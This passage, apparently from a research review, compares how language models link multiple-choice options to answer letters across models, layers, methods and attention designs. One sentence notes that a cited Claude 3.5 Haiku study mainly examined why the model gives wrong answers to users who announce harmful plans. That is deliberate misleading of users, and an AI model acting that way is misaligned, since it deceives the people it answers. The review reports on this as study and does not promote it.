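| Llama 2 7B | 32 | – | 18 and 24 (56% and 75%) | Patching of single heads |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–21 (38–66%) | – | Match between queries and keys |
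| Olmo-7B-SFT | 32 | 21 (66%) | 23–30 (72–94%) | Patching; vocabulary projection |
| Olmo 0724 7B Instruct | 32 | 24 (75%) | 26–29 (81–91%) | Patching; vocabulary projection |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 16–22 (57–79%) | 23 (82%) | Match between queries and keys; vocabulary projection with unusual letters |

The Chinchilla row gives the layers of the most prominent content gatherer and the strongest correct-letter head that Lieberum and colleagues found. The matches between queries and keys come from *Listening to the Wise Few*, and the heads in Llama 2 7B come from Yang and colleagues. The other figures come from the two versions of the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues.

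Papers also differ in whether they call the first layer 0 or 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues number the layers from 1 in their formulas, but they describe layers 29 to 31 as the last ones in a 32-layer model, so they must count from 0 in their results. Olmo's layer 24 is therefore the 25th layer, 78% of the way through the model instead of 75%. Wong and colleagues also count from 0. The formula for Chinchilla sums over layers 1 to 80, but the paper doesn't specify whether the head names use the same numbering. The choice changes a layer's relative depth by less than four percentage points in any of these models, too little to affect the comparison.

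The phrase "middle layers" causes more confusion. Wiegreffe and colleagues use it for layers that include Olmo's layer 24. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) divides a 24-layer model into equal thirds called early, middle and late. Layer 24 would be late in Olmo but early in Chinchilla by that rule. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which studies hints that draw models towards a wrong option, uses the term for the six layers just below the first head that reads the hinted letter. These are layers 10 to 15 in one 32-layer model and 12 to 17 in another, roughly the second quarter of the network.

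### How far method and prompt explain the spread

Some of the variation in reported depth comes from comparing different measurements. In Olmo-7B-SFT, patching places the answer at layer 21, while vocabulary projection places it around layer 30, a difference of 28% of the model's depth.

The figures for Chinchilla give the layers of individual heads, while the patching results for Olmo give the layer after which the whole vector at the final position settles the answer. If someone patched whole vectors in Chinchilla, the answer would probably switch somewhat above layer 24, because heads in layers 26 to 35 also help direct the correct-letter heads, and by about layer 40, where the strongest correct-letter head copies the letter. The switch would then come at most around 50% of the way through the model, compared with 75% in Olmo.

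Differences in the test questions are unlikely to explain why the findings differ between models. Olmo's key layer is the same on Colors and HellaSwag, and Lieberum and colleagues report that Chinchilla relied on largely the same components for MMLU and for their word-matching test.

The format of the prompt could matter more. The Chinchilla prompts contained no worked examples and ended in an opening bracket, while the Olmo prompts in the table contained three examples and ended in a colon. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the key layers differ with the number of examples. The predicted letter's score rises far more in Olmo's last layers with three examples than with none, and this rise coincides with a temporary drop in the scores of the valid letters at layer 28.

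Models differ even when the method and the prompt stay the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched Llama 2 13B Chat and Olmo-7B-SFT in the same way, and the answer switched at 38% to 53% of the depth in Llama and at 66% in Olmo. The most effective layers in Kim and colleagues' knockouts also lay at different relative depths, from just above the middle of a 40-layer video model to the very top of a 28-layer one. Method and prompt therefore can't explain all of the variation, and nobody has shown what explains the rest.

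### Letter order in Llama and Qwen

Model families may also differ in how closely they tie an option's position to its usual letter. Wong and colleagues plotted the vectors at the letter tokens before and after rearranging the letters. In Qwen3-8B, the plot's layout changed substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the vectors seemed to depend more on the order of the list.

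Two results from other studies fit this contrast. When the printed letters are Q, Z, R and X, Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first favours A, B, C and D. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not describe this for Llama 3.1 8B. In *MIB*, random letters hurt the performance of Qwen 2.5 0.5B far more than that of Llama 3.1 8B.

The pattern is suggestive, but the Llama model in *MIB* is 16 times the size of the Qwen model, and small models may handle unusual letters less well. Olmo makes the same detour as Qwen, so the detour isn't unique to one family. Wong and colleagues also base their contrast on how two-dimensional plots look, without measuring how much the layout changed.

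### Size and training data

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can match options to their letters. Chinchilla 7B could not match a word to its letter, but a Llama model with 3 billion parameters later passed a very similar test, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B answers all the ordinary colour questions in *MIB* correctly. The Qwen model's trouble with random letters suggests that size may still affect how well the ability carries over to unusual lists, although the models in that comparison also come from different families.

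Training is a more likely explanation than size for Chinchilla 7B's poor performance. Across Olmo's checkpoints, accuracy on Colors rises from guessing to near-perfect while the model's size stays the same. If training had stopped before that rise, the 7B model would have seemed too small for the task. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data. If so, only the largest model may have learned the format, because larger models need fewer examples, but this remains a guess.

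### Instruction tuning

Models don't need instruction tuning to link options to their letters. Olmo learned the multiple-choice format during pretraining, before any instruction tuning. But tuning could still train more attention heads for the task or change how a model uses the heads that already do it.

Gupta and colleagues tested these possibilities for a related behaviour. They added a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", to questions that a model had answered correctly. When the model switched to the hinted option, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the final position, with its output from the run without the hint, and checked whether the right answer came back. Replacing the outputs of the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B across four kinds of hint.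 Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

Some of these heads mostly attend to the hinted letter. In plain text, the strongest such head in each base model (the version before instruction tuning) already ranked first or second in its range of layers for attention to that letter. To test whether tuning had changed the heads themselves, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the tuned model. The tuned model followed hints about as often as before, so those weights don't account for the difference between the two models.

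A small amount of tuning can nevertheless change when the heads act. In a chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely gave correct answers and rarely switched to the hinted option. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints. It then followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. However, when given no hints, it answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, and that version answered 73%.

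These results concern hints, not ordinary binding. A hint names the letter outright, so a head can copy B without connecting it to the second option. Gupta and colleagues also point out a weakness in the attention measure. The hinted letter appears in the list of options as well, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option. For binding, the results are mainly a warning about method. Four of the six base models barely answered correctly in chat format, so a test in that format could make it seem as if instruction tuning had created an ability that was already there.

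A space at the end of a prompt can make a base model fail a letter test even if nothing is wrong with its symbol binding. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that several base models did poorly when a prompt asking for a letter had a space after its final colon. They often ended the text there instead of answering, while instruction-tuned models handled the space.

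### Grouped-query attention

Models also differ in how their attention heads are built. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head computes its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

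*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), listed for ICML 2026, argues that attention design matters more than model size for how concentrated a circuit is. It compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. None of its three tasks is multiple choice. The models complete a sentence with the name of the person who received something, continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recall facts. Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The fact-recall results use only facts that all models in a family knew.

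| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast may not be due to the attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that a fair test would need matched models with and without grouped queries. The factual task also used plain sentences as prompts for Pythia but questions for Qwen. The choice of facts matters too. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it could recall instead of the shared ones, the count fell from 93 to 4.

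The counts may not be comparable either. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen affects six or seven heads at once, whereas disabling a head in Pythia affects only that head. In the two larger Qwen models, the head that does the most harm when disabled, for both names and facts, is in the first layer, and disabling it could disrupt how the model processes text in general. Disabling a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that doesn't rule this out.

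The paper also claims that factual recall in Qwen comes to depend on a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The number of ablations needed should show this change most directly, but it is in doubt because the text gives eight for the 0.5B model and the table gives one, the same as for the larger models. Disabling all the heads in the first layer lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two, which is separate evidence of a change between these sizes.

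The studies of lettered answers don't clearly support extending the argument about grouped-query attention to symbol binding. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the size of an attention sublayer in Olmo at about 67 million parameters, which is the total for four full 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, so Olmo's heads evidently don't share keys and values. Yet a single head is responsible for the switch at layer 24. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of hints was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, which belongs to a family that uses grouped-query attention, than in the smaller models where eight heads were enough. Grouped-query attention is therefore not necessary for concentrated letter circuits, and it may not be sufficient.

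### Large and commercial models

Chinchilla 70B is still the largest model with a detailed account of how it links an option's content to its letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* covers more models in less depth. It reports heads that select the right option in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families, so such heads are probably not limited to one family or size. This doesn't show that all these models get the letter in the same way, because the paper's score doesn't measure what the heads copy.

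The closest evidence for commercial models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used 129 two-option questions that the model answered correctly under normal conditions. They describe attention heads that attend more to the correct option, including the newline after it, and pass its letter to later tokens. These heads respond to features that signal the need for a multiple-choice answer on the query side, and to "correct answer" features on the key side.

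This is consistent with information passing through the end of the chosen option, as in several open models. But Goel and colleagues mainly studied why the model gives wrong answers to users who announce harmful plans. They don't trace how the letter gets to the newline, or whether a later head looks it up at the letter token. They give no layer numbers, so Claude can't be added to the depth table, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

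### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. No published study appears to have traced how such a model produces lettered answers. Attention would still have to carry information between tokens, but the MLPs' role could be quite different. For example, the model could use different experts for A and B to do what the symbol-binding and letter-specific MLPs do in Chinchilla.

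Patching would also be harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which studies knowledge rather than lettered options, suppressed one attention head in a Qwen model. The average probability that the router assigned to its top four experts fell by 54%. If patching an attention head changes the answer letter in such a model, the head may have carried the letter itself, or it may only have changed which experts processed the final position.

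### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a letter. Lieberum, Wiegreffe, Wong, Gupta and their colleagues all examine the letter the model predicts at the end of the prompt, before it has written anything. *Listening to the Wise Few* also takes its scores at the last token of the prompt, even for the versions of other models that DeepSeek trained to reason. Its results therefore show that option-selecting heads remain after training for reasoning, but not whether the model relies on them once it has written out its reasoning.

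Written reasoning could change the task. If a model has written "corn is yellow, so the answer is A", it can copy the final letter from its own text, because the binding took place when it first wrote A, perhaps hundreds of tokens earlier. If it has written only "corn is yellow", it still has to find the letter in the list of options, but it no longer needs a mark on the correct option to identify it, because "yellow" appears in its own text right before the answer. Wong and colleagues also warn that models may use different strategies when a prompt asks for an explanation or step-by-step reasoning.

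Researchers can apply the same tools to written reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* patches attention heads on 32 arithmetic word problems to measure how much of the difference between answers with and without reasoning those heads account for. To study letters, one could let a model reason about the corn item, then move yellow to B in the list without changing the written reasoning. If the reasoning names only the colour, a model that uses the list to find the letter should answer B. If the reasoning already names A, the answer would show whether the model relies on that reasoning or on the list.
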